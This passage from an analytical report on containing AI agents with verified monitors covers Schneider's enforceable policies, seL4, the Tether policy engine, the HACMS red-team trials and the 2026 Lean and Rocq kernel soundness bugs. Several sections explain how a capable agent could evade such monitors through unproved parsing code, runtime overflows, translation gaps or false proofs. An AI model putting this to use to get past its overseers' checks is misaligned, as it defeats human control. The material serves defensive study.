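*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that every method of containment gives up generality, speed or exactness. A monitor that refuses whenever it cannot determine whether an action is allowed gives up exactness, which is usually the smallest loss of the three.

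### Schneider's theorem

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps a program has taken so far and its only power is to stop the program. Any such rule must meet three conditions:

- It judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right. The monitor cannot see the future, so it cannot let a violation pass in the hope that the program will make amends.
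- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions *safety properties*. The term has little to do with danger, so even a rule against opening files with long names would qualify. The policy in the running example is one too, since any violation is a particular request that should not have run, such as a read outside the folder. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, a monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file.

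The rule "the agent must eventually send a report" is not a safety property. The agent could always send the report later, so there is no moment at which it has broken the rule. Adding a deadline creates such a moment. If the agent must report by its 900th request, the monitor can stop it when it has not yet reported and that request is not a report. The agent then never breaks the rule, but the staff still have no report, because a monitor of this kind can prevent actions but cannot make the agent do its job.

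Monitors cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because stopping a program does not stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) later refined the theory by distinguishing the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. The monitor must also be able to compute whether the history so far breaks the rule. Hamlen and colleagues note that Schneider left this condition implicit.

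*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends these results to AI agents that use tools, such as an assistant that sends email and moves money. A monitor can cap the daily payments to each recipient by keeping a total for each one, and it can block all messages once the user has withdrawn permission. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce. Each violation happens at a definite step, but recognising one means judging what a text reveals, and Ray assumes that only a fallible classifier can do that. Most rules about what the running example's reports may say would have the same problem.

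### Monitors that can hold actions back

Some monitors can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own, as well as stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied these monitors, which they call *edit automata*, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005).

Suppose a rule requires that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. After a payment, the run violates the rule until the confirmation arrives. A monitor that can only stop the program must either let the payment through and risk that the confirmation never comes, or stop the program and risk blocking a run that would have complied. An edit automaton can hold the payment back while making it appear to the program that the payment went through. If the confirmation arrives, the automaton releases both. Otherwise, the payment is never made.

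This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An endless run satisfies such a rule if and only if it reaches an acceptable state infinitely often. Each time the run reaches an acceptable state, the monitor can release everything it has held back. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are many rules about transactions.

The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property if the program can have several files open at once. The program could always open the next file before closing the previous one. It would eventually close every file, but the files would never all be closed at the same time, so the monitor could never safely release the actions it was holding back.

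To hold an action back, the monitor must also be able to pretend to the program that the action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues note that it cannot pretend to send an email if the program then needs to read the reply. Ray proves that a monitor that must decide before each irreversible action can enforce only safety properties, so such a monitor cannot enforce the payment rule. Letting it substitute one action for another does not allow it to enforce any more rules.

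Much of what people want agents to do is irreversible in this sense, so Schneider's limit still mostly applies to containment. Editing can be useful within that limit. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), which covers a standard way to connect agents to tools, uses an edit automaton to insert a request for the user's consent before high-risk operations.

### Why a monitor cannot see noninterference in a single run

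An edit automaton still sees only one run at a time, which is not enough to enforce noninterference, here the requirement that deleting everything the payroll system does would leave what the agent sees unchanged. Suppose the project folder contains a status file, and the whole system can produce these two runs:

| Run | Payroll system | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | records a pay rise | reads the status file and sees 1 |
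| 2 | does nothing | reads the status file and sees 0 |

The agent makes one permitted request in each run, but it learns from the file whether there has been a pay rise. If the file always contained 1, run 1 would be the same, but the agent would learn nothing from it because it would have seen a 1 anyway. A monitor watching run 1 therefore sees the same events in the leaky system as in the secure one. The two systems differ in what the agent would have seen in a different run, where the payroll system did nothing.

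Clarkson and Schneider formalized this in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary property is a set *P* of acceptable runs, and a system whose possible runs form the set *S* has the property if *S* ⊆ *P*. Removing runs from *S* can never destroy the property. Noninterference instead requires that for every run *t* in *S*, *S* also contain a run *t*′ with no secret inputs and the same visible events. Removing *t*′ can therefore break it. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on the whole set of runs *hyperproperties*.

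They illustrate the difference with a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, where the choice among the three is left open. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If we keep only the runs in which the system takes the third option, the resulting system always reveals the secret.

This affects the refinement method that Moon and Varshney use to carry a policy from an abstract model to a program. A program that refines a model may have fewer possible runs than the model. Losing runs doesn't break a rule about individual steps, but it can break secrecy. Anyone who wants to establish noninterference has to prove it for the whole system, as researchers have done for seL4, and check that the proof carries over to the code. Clarkson and Schneider show that such proofs carry over for some hyperproperties but not all.

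A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file. But that ban would defeat the purpose of the running example's agent, which is to read files and report on them. Hamlen and colleagues describe a less drastic option for a file whose existence is secret. No monitor can determine from a single run whether a program has reacted to the file, but the system's operators can alter the program so that every directory listing it retrieves omits the file, which leaves it nothing to react to.

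The monitor's refusals need the same care because they can also leak information. If the agent requests a payroll file and the monitor replies "forbidden" when the file exists and "not found" when it does not, the agent learns whether the file exists.

### Rules about consequences

People usually care more about what an action leads to than about the action itself, but a monitor cannot in general compute whether an action will lead to harm later. Suppose the agent sends a report that contains a program, and an employee runs it on another computer. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that whether a program will do harm is, in general, undecidable. Waiting no longer helps, because the harmful step would happen where the monitor cannot block it.

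Jilk discusses a similar case, in which an agent builds its own successor. The rules would have to permit only successors that also follow the rules, and no program can decide this for every successor. Requiring each successor to run behind the same governor might avoid the problem, but it would restrict the kinds of successor the agent could build. Jilk is also unsure whether a governor could always tell that the agent had properly installed the successor's governor.

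Rules about consequences in the physical world are even harder to enforce, because predicting those consequences requires a model of the world. Physics allows only limited prediction of chaotic systems, and models of human behavior are much less accurate. Jilk considers the rule "never kill a human". A list of forbidden weapons and poisons would never be complete, and a ban on *causing* a death would require the monitor to determine what counts as a cause. Jilk concludes that people should stop discussing the safety of general AI in terms of certainty. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) goes further and argues that humans cannot fully control advanced AI.

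These arguments count against a guarantee that nothing bad will happen, which is a much stronger claim than saying the agent will follow a computable rule. To use a monitor, designers have to replace the outcome they want with a rule about actions. For example, the company could limit each report to ten numbers, which a monitor can easily check. But staff will act on those numbers, and the monitor cannot predict the results.

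## What has been proved about real monitors, and how has verified software fared under attack?

Researchers have proved several real monitors correct, some down to the machine code. Professional attackers, random testing tools and an AI agent have tried to break these monitors and other verified software. They found many flaws, nearly all in code the proofs did not cover or in assumptions the proofs relied on.

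### seL4

seL4 is the most thoroughly verified operating-system kernel. It is a *microkernel*, the small part of an operating system that must run with full control of the hardware. A program on seL4 can use a region of memory or a message channel only if it holds a *capability*, a token kept by the kernel that combines a reference to the object with a set of rights over it. This makes seL4 a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, but it controls access to memory and messages instead of files and emails.

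In the running example, a designer could put the agent in one compartment and the monitor, with its step counter, in another. Only the monitor would have channels to the disk and the staff. The kernel would then stop the agent from reaching the counter or bypassing the monitor. Someone would still have to prove that the monitor's own code follows its rules.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, completed the first proof, for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs, to connect three descriptions of the kernel:

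- The abstract specification gives the effect of each request a program can make, but not how the kernel achieves it. It is 4,900 lines long.
- The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and is 13,000 lines long.
- The C code comes to 15,000 lines once translated into Isabelle's language.

Each description refines the one above it, in much the same sense as in Moon and Varshney's theorem. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third of the size of the code and much easier to reason about.

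Later work extended the proofs down to machine code and up from the abstract specification to security properties. On some processors, automatic tools now prove that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains the security theorems in plain terms. *Authority confinement* means that no component ever gains more rights than the access policy gives it. The integrity theorem holds whatever requests a component makes, and the confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference that exempts the channels the policy allows.

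These theorems hold only if the system is set up suitably. If a designer gives the agent's compartment write access to the monitor's memory, the kernel will let the agent write there. For some configurations, a further proof covers the program that creates the compartments when the machine starts.

The 2009 proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, nine of them on reusable tools and libraries and 11 on the proof of seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to need about six person-years of proof. AI has since taken over much of this kind of work, at least for small programs such as PocketFlow.

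Changes can also take a lot of work to verify. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but took a person-year to verify, because it invalidated facts that the rest of the proof relied on. A company that expects to revise its agent's policy every month would do better to verify a monitor that reads the permitted folders and tools from a list, and then revise the policy by editing the list.

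Verification also exposed 144 defects in the kernel's C code, a small program written by experts. Student projects and work on moving the kernel to another type of processor had found 16 others before verification began in earnest, so ordinary use had missed nine-tenths of the known defects. Most of the 144 were simple mistakes such as typos or misread specifications, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the hardware signalled "no interrupt" with one value and the code checked for a different one.

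Not every version of seL4 has every proof. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends and maintains the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors on 21 August 2026. It had proved functional correctness and integrity for those processors in the previous two years. On 29 June it proved functional correctness on RISC-V processors for the *mixed-criticality* configuration, which lets urgent and less important tasks share a processor. That proof still has to be carried over to 64-bit Arm. Until June, the information-flow proof also required a single timetable for sharing processor time among compartments, fixed for the life of the system. Proofcraft removed that restriction, so designers can now switch between several timetables, such as one for start-up and one for normal operation.

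### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what has to be true for the theorems to apply to a real machine:

| Assumption | Extent |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm, and a similar amount on other processors |
| The start-up code leaves the kernel in a proper initial state | About 1,200 lines |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Part of the assembly code |
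| People identified every condition under which the kernel's own memory behaves normally | Isabelle checks the conditions on the list but not that the list is complete |
| The hardware matches the formal model and nobody has tampered with it | The whole machine |
| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or well behaved | Every such device, with its driver |
| The model includes every channel through which information can leak | Needed for confidentiality only, and known to be false because the model omits timing |

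The unproved software is about 1,540 lines, which a careful reviewer could read in a few days. There is no comparable figure for the hardware or the information channels. The theorems also depend on the logic being consistent and on Isabelle having checked the proof correctly. The seL4 developers consider these assumptions much safer than the ones in the table.

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, even in the verified configurations, including the hardware assumptions, the compiler assumptions and the start-up code. They also found defects in mature versions without proofs, such as the one that runs a single kernel across several processor cores.

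The Foundation exists to promote seL4, but the code is public and a single counterexample would refute the claim. However, the claim covers only departures from the specification. The developers test separately for behaviour that matches the specification but surprises users.

### A verified hypervisor

A *hypervisor* divides one computer into several virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. Cloud companies use hypervisors to keep customers apart, and an agent could run in its own virtual machine. Linux and its built-in hypervisor, KVM, together have more than 2 million lines of code, which is too many to verify.

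*A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides KVM into a small trusted core and an untrusted remainder. The core, 3,800 lines long, controls all access to the virtual machines' memory. The rest of KVM, including Linux, runs with fewer privileges, and the proof holds however it behaves. The researchers proved that neither this untrusted part nor another virtual machine can obtain or alter a virtual machine's private data. The proof covers several processors running at once, and the work took two person-years.

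The proof covers the core's C and assembly code, so it applies to the running program and not only to a design. It assumes that the compiler and the model of the processor are correct, and it does not cover side channels.

Most of the bugs the researchers found in their core appeared only when they tried to prove noninterference. The code met its specification, but the specification was insecure. They illustrate a related danger with an update to a table that sets which memory a virtual machine may use. Suppose the code writes a wrong entry and then corrects it. Older refinement methods would accept the code because the final table is right, but before the correction, a program on another processor could read memory that isn't its own. A proof of secrecy therefore has to cover intermediate steps as well as final results.

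### A verified box for an oracle

*Verification / Security / Containment* (Kumar, 2019) presented a verified box for an *oracle*, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. An answer can still do harm if it breaks the software that displays it or manipulates the person who reads it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had proposed removing the oracle's incentive to cause such harm by rewarding it only when nobody sees its answer.

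Kumar's oracle had the toy task of factoring a product of two primes. The box read the oracle's answer and drew a random character. With probability one half, it printed the answer and gave no reward. Otherwise it erased the answer and gave a reward of 1 if the two numbers multiplied to the right product. The box accepted only a well-formed pair of numbers, which leaves the oracle little room to manipulate a reader.

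The final theorem is about the x86 machine code. Kumar obtained it with CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof. People still have to trust that the computer loads the code correctly and behaves as the model describes. In a separate demonstration, Kumar reported verified software running on a processor whose design was also verified. People still had to trust the tools that turn the design into a circuit, the external memory and the formal requirements.

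The box is the closest of these examples to containing an AI, and its proof covers lower levels of the system than most do. But it shows only that such a proof is feasible for a specification of about ten lines. Even there, a comment in the published listing wrongly labels the branch that prints the answer as the one that erases it. The mistake is harmless, since both branches are equally likely, but a proof would not have caught it because comments have no effect on a program.

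### Tether and other policy engines for agents

Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) is a monitor for coding agents that can run any shell command. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds any network traffic, and records the command's requests to the operating system. It uses this record to work out what the command did, such as copying one file to another or uploading a file. It then checks those actions against a policy and either makes the changes permanent or discards them.

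Tether also tracks where sensitive data has gone. Suppose an agent is allowed to upload a status report but not the company's inventory. It uploads the report, then copies the inventory over it and runs the same upload command again. Tether marked the report as sensitive when the agent made the copy, so it blocks the second upload. The same rule works however many temporary files the agent copies the data through.

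Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language and the monitor in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so their proofs are about the same definitions the monitor runs. They proved, for example, that adding a permissive rule to a policy never overrides a refusal by an existing rule. They also proved that their 24-rule test policy satisfies seven security requirements over action sequences of any length. One of these requirements is that secret data never enters the agent's context.

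No proof covers the part of Tether that turns the operating system's records into actions. If that part misses a copy, the verified monitor applies its rules correctly but to inaccurate information. The researchers tested this part with randomly generated chains of file operations, and with Gemini 3.8 Flash as an attacker. The attacker succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version. One gap involved hard links, which give a single file more than one name. After three rounds of repairs, the success rate was zero.

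On two collections of recorded agent sessions, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless sessions. Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor that is itself a language model, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless sessions. Tether's scope excludes the 20% to 30% of sessions in each collection that depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote, such as malicious code in a file it was allowed to edit. No formal monitor could have judged those sessions. The researchers had also refined Tether's policy by running drafts of it on traces from these collections, which may have inflated its perfect score.

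A faster monitor may have a weaker guarantee. Sistla and colleagues suggest that busy systems could run a version written in another language and test it against the Lean version, as the developers of the policy language Cedar did. The proof would then cover only the Lean version, and the evidence that the running code agrees with it would come from tests.

### The helicopter trials

The best-known attack on a system built around seL4 took place in HACMS, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA that aimed to build vehicles hackers could not take over. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the trials on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

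DARPA hired a "red team" of professional penetration testers and first gave it six weeks with the original vehicles. The team broke into all of them and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. The researchers then rebuilt the software in three 18-month phases, and the red team attacked again at the end of each. The team had the source code and all the design documents, and it also sat in on design meetings, according to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*.

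In the first phase the researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, in languages that rule out common memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked proper credentials. After six weeks, the red team had failed to break in.

The trial in the second phase was closer to containing an AI agent. The computer that handled communications and flight plans now ran seL4 with two compartments, one for the critical software and one for Linux with an unverified camera application. The researchers gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, where it could run any code. After six weeks, the team had not broken out or disrupted the flight of either vehicle. In one test, it attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed only the camera application.

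The third phase added a monitor in the sense used here, a program that keeps the vehicle inside a permitted area by overriding any other software that would take it out. The researchers proved the helicopter's version functionally correct and relied on seL4 to protect it from tampering. In the final demonstration, neither malicious software from a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera with malware already installed could make the helicopter leave the permitted area. Boeing flew the helicopter under attack in February 2017 with a safety pilot aboard, though DARPA's *HACMS* reports two test pilots.

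Unlike most security tests, the trials included a comparison. The same kind of team, given the same six weeks, easily defeated the original vehicles. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs, because the rebuilt vehicles also had separate compartments, safer programming languages and authenticated messages. A careful but unverified design with those features might also have withstood six weeks of attack.

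DARPA overstates the result when it writes that the red team was "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in its compartment, since *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* states that the tools did not yet provide an overall proof of the system's security. The guarantee also depended on hardware that the programme assumed to be correct. The rules excluded hardware attacks and physical access, and the quadcopter's security analysis excluded radio jamming.

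### Random programs and distributed systems

Compilers were an early test of whether proofs prevent bugs in practice. Xavier Leroy wrote CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, and proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. In 2011, John Regehr's group tested CompCert and many other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. A compiler has a bug if it crashes on such a program or produces machine code that gives the wrong result.

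The group found 325 bugs across the compilers, including some in CompCert, as Fisher and colleagues recount. CompCert's bugs were in its model of the hardware and in its front end, which reads the source program and was unverified at the time. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle part after about six years of processor time, though it found some in the middle part of every other compiler. Leroy's team later verified CompCert's front end.

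Random programs are a demanding test of a compiler because they combine features in ways no human programmer would. But because they are random, they don't target the compiler's unproved parts. A person or an agent looking for the flaw in the front end could have started by checking which part of CompCert had no proof.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems for keeping data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered.

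The connecting layer is a small part of such a system, but it has to translate real events, such as lost or repeated network messages and disks that fail halfway through a write, into the simpler events that the proof describes. A monitor for an AI agent has a similar layer, which turns a string of characters into a request such as "read this file". If that layer interprets the file's name differently from the operating system, the verified check will approve one file and the computer will open another.

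### An AI agent attacks lean-zip

In April 2026 a programmer used an AI agent to attack lean-zip, a verified program for compressing and decompressing files. Ten AI agents had written it in Lean and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original.

For the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip so that the attacking agent, a Claude model, would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that feed a target huge numbers of altered inputs and check for crashes, and wrote 48 test files modelled on past flaws in similar software. The fuzzers ran lean-zip 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours.

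They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two flaws outside it. One was in the unverified code that reads an archive's list of contents. This code accepted the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash.

The other flaw was more serious because it was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested a very large block of memory, a sum in the runtime wrapped around to a small number, as the one-byte step counter does in the running example. The program then received a tiny block and wrote far past its end. When the author wrote, the flaw affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

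A monitor written in Lean, such as Tether, relies on that runtime too, and Sistla and colleagues include the runtime in their trusted computing base. An attacker who could trigger such an error inside the monitor might not need to find a gap in its policy, even though the flaw does not make any theorem about Tether false.

The theorem about decompression contributed less to the clean result than it might seem. A proof helps against an attacker only if it covers what the attacker can send, and this one covers only files made by lean-zip's own compressor. An attacker supplies files that no compressor would make. Against those, the main protection came from the Lean language, which rules out most memory errors in any program written in it.

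### The libcrux dispute

In every case so far, the verified part held up. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who runs the auditing firm Symbolic Software, reported an apparent exception. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. The messaging app Signal is among the software that depends on them.

Nine of the flaws were in unverified code. One caused decryption failures in Signal because code for different types of processor ordered bytes differently. In another, a counter wrapped around to zero, though its values should never repeat. Repeated values can let an attacker read or forge messages.

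The other four were in the verified specification and proof code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains three of them, all in libcrux's version of ML-KEM, a US standard for exchanging secret keys. (Kobeissi's publications call Cryspen "CE Labs".) One is simple enough to check by hand. ML-KEM shortens numbers to *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand a short number *y*, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder:

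correct: ⌊(3329·*y* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋  
libcrux specification: ⌊(3329·*y* + 1664) / 2ᵈ⌋

1,664 is correct for the opposite operation, which divides by 3,329, and someone seems to have copied it from there. With *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the correct answer is 0, but the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by saying that the two formulas disagree on every input for the sizes it lists, since both give 0 for *d* = 11 and *y* = 0.

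Another of the specification's formulas left out a necessary conversion between two ways of representing the same data. The running code was correct in both cases. The third flaw was a false statement, inside a proof, that numbers up to 4,095 fit in a single bit.

A proof checker should have rejected all of this, because it could not have proved that correct code matches a wrong specification or that 4,095 fits in one bit. But the project's settings made the checker accept the relevant files without checking them, in one case because the check was slow. Symbolic Software found no automatic process in the project that ever ran the slow checks, although the documentation listed that file as fully verified.

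So these three flaws were inside the part that Cryspen described as verified but outside the part that a machine had checked, which means they are not cases of a checked proof failing. The fourth flaw, in the signature scheme ML-DSA, comes closer. The specification of a multiplication was wrong, and proofs about a fast version of the code were unsound because they took that specification as an axiom.

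Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the earliest findings on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He accepted that verified libraries have bugs and acknowledged two recent ones in libcrux's unverified code, but wrote that nobody had yet found any in the verified code. He added that libcrux was still a pre-release, that Cryspen documented which parts it had verified, and that every change had to pass verification again. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the skipped checks. The post does not address the three flaws, which Symbolic Software published in response to it.

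The dispute was bitter, and both sides had something to gain. Symbolic Software sells audits and released a rival to hpke-rs in May. The company says Cryspen blocked it and closed its proposed fixes before adopting them. Cryspen's security advisory, as copied in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-21481* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the fixed bugs. Anyone can check the technical claims by comparing the formulas with the published standard, so they do not depend on who behaved well.

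There is also some evidence that libcrux's running code is sound even where its specification was wrong. bshastry, in *cross checking post quantum kem part 2*, ran the ML-KEM code against other libraries about 10 million times and found no disagreement. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but judged that the two projects handled them very differently. The important differences were in whether a project documented the limits of its proofs, ran the proofs automatically and described them clearly to users.

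### Where the failures were

Most failures in these studies were outside what had been proved: in the code that reads files or communicates over the network, the runtime underneath, models of the hardware, and parts nobody had yet verified. Bhargavan reports the same pattern from nine years of HACL*, an older cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. Most of the bugs users found were in its 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, although the verified part produced 135,000 lines.

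This is what one would expect if proofs work, but it also helps an attacker decide where to look. Designers usually publish which parts they have verified, as they should, and an agent that reads the list can ignore those parts and attack the rest. In the running example, the agent would spend no effort on the three rules for counting and permitting requests, and all of it on how the monitor reads a file's name, what the compiler can open and how the machine starts.

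Wrong specifications are the main exception to the pattern, because the proof succeeds but the result is still bad. Examples include the insecure specifications in the KVM work, the three that Fonseca and colleagues found, and two more that Bhargavan's team had to correct in HACL*. People found them by trying to prove a further property, by testing, or by reading.

Translation is another weak point. Verification tools often check a mathematical model that another program has extracted from the code, and the model may differ from the code. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, exploited such differences in hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's code for its proof checker. According to Symbolic Software (2026), each demonstration was valid code that passed the usual tests and that hax translated without a warning, but the code had a security flaw that was missing from the model.

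Honest programmers may rarely stumble into such a gap, but an untrusted AI that writes both the program and its proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, has a reason to look for one. Besides checking the proof, people then have to either trust the translation or use a method that covers the machine code itself, as seL4's developers and Kumar did.

### What a stronger attacker might find

The lean-zip test illustrates how little testing can establish about a determined attacker. Suppose, generously, that all *N* = 105,823,818 runs used independent random files and none caused a failure. If a random file causes a failure with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*N*, so we could be fairly confident that fewer than one file in 35 million would cause a failure.

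That bound is reassuring only for files that arrive at random. There are about 10³⁷⁵ possible files of 156 bytes, the size of one that crashed lean-zip, and the bound would allow more than 10³⁶⁰ of them to be dangerous. An attacker needs only one, and a more capable attacker can work out which one from the code instead of guessing. Real fuzzers learn from earlier runs, so they do better than random guessing, but nobody can put a comparable bound on what they miss.

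A relevant, checked proof covers the files that nobody tried, so this limit matters mainly for the unproved parts.

The HACMS trials have the same limit. The red team already knew everything about the vehicles, so a more capable attacker would gain from seeing implications that the team missed and from having longer than six weeks. The team's failure is good evidence that the rebuilt vehicles had no flaw that skilled professionals could find in that time, but much weaker evidence that the roughly 1,540 unproved lines of seL4, the drivers and the processor had no flaws at all.

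None of these attackers tried to disturb the memory chips, time the monitor's replies or persuade an engineer to grant an exception. The trials either forbade such attacks or did not call for them, so we cannot infer from their clean results how a monitor would fare against an agent that used them.

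## Can a capable agent get a false proof accepted?

A capable agent can sometimes get a false proof accepted if it chooses the proof. In 2026, AI models helped people find several flaws that made widely used proof checkers accept false statements. How much this matters for a monitor depends on who wrote the monitor's proof and whether the agent can submit its own proofs.

### How a proof checker works

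A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. One rule allows *B* to follow from *A* and "if *A* then *B*". A program checks a line that uses this rule by finding the two earlier lines and comparing them with the rule symbol by symbol. The check does not depend on why the proof works or how anyone thought of it.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If there are ten plausible moves at each point and the proof takes 100 steps, a blind search has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences to try, while the checker looks at only 100 steps. Good mathematicians and AI models do far better than blind search, but they still have to search. The search can use any method, including a neural network's guesses, because a wrong guess fails the check.

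This division of labour goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant of the 1970s. As *50 years of proof assistants* explains, its programming language allowed a program to produce a "theorem" only by applying inference rules to axioms or other theorems. Users could write search procedures as elaborate as they liked without making the logic unsound. In Lean and in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, the search procedure writes out a complete proof and a separate program checks it afterwards, an arrangement described in Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*. This checker is the *proof kernel*, the part everyone has to trust. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines it as the minimum machinery needed to construct statements in Lean's logic and check them.

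Checking a proof is fast only if each step is fast. Some steps require calculation, and until August 2026 a short proof could make Lean's kernel compute a number many gigabytes long. The kernel now limits numbers to 128 megabytes by default, though users can raise the limit. A monitor that checks proofs needs limits like this, or an agent could stall it with a short file.

Every rule in the kernel also has to be correct, because one contradiction is enough to prove anything. Suppose a faulty rule lets a proof reach 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by 5,000 gives 0 = 5,000. In the running example, a step counter that reads 5,000 is then equal to 0, which is below the limit of 1,000, so a monitor that lets the agent continue has "provably" kept to its limit. A bug in an obscure rule that honest proofs may never use is therefore as useful to an attacker as a bug in the most basic rule.

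### The bugs of 2026

A *soundness bug* lets a checker accept a false statement. In 2026 a researcher working with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven in Rocq's kernel. The best-documented cases are in Lean.

The most public case concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar, who had built the verified box for an oracle, published an AI-assisted "disproof". Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan, the programmer who had run an AI agent on lean-zip, reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

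Their account, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains how the proof got past both checkers. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one component of certain complicated data types. nanoda did check that component, but an older version missed a wrong name inside it. The proof had an expression there that Lean never inspected and the old nanoda would accept. Getting past both checkers therefore took two unrelated bugs, and nanoda's had been fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

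On 22 July, six days before that report, Lean (2026) released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to derive a contradiction, according to Lean's notes for September (2026). One was in the runtime, the supporting code where the lean-zip test had also exposed an overflow.

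| Fixed | Where the fault was | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A missing check for undefined variables in some definitions | Not reported |
| 28 July | A missing check on part of a data type | Yes, through a different bug in an older version |
| 21 August | A store of earlier comparisons, which made an answer depend on the order of questions | No |
| 21 August | A test of whether an expression is a proposition | Yes |
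| 21 August | A counter in the runtime that could wrap around, on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | No |

Lean's notes of 10 August 2026 list another three soundness fixes, which makes eight in a month, a lot for a proof checker. The bugs were there before, and people had only just acquired good tools for finding them, so the fixes don't show that Lean became less reliable. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Machine Logic's response to the Collatz affair, acknowledges that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle, the program that checks seL4's proofs.

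A false proof can also look checked when the kernel is not at fault. Trail of Bits, a security company, got Lean's editor to display its marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a function for cutting up text, which its researchers were reviewing with GPT-5.6. The function's compiled version did not match its mathematical description. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code but records that reliance as an extra axiom, so anyone relying on a proof should check its axioms as well as the editor's marks.

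Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more of this. He wrote in a comment that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted in Brossard 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

### Who can reach the checker

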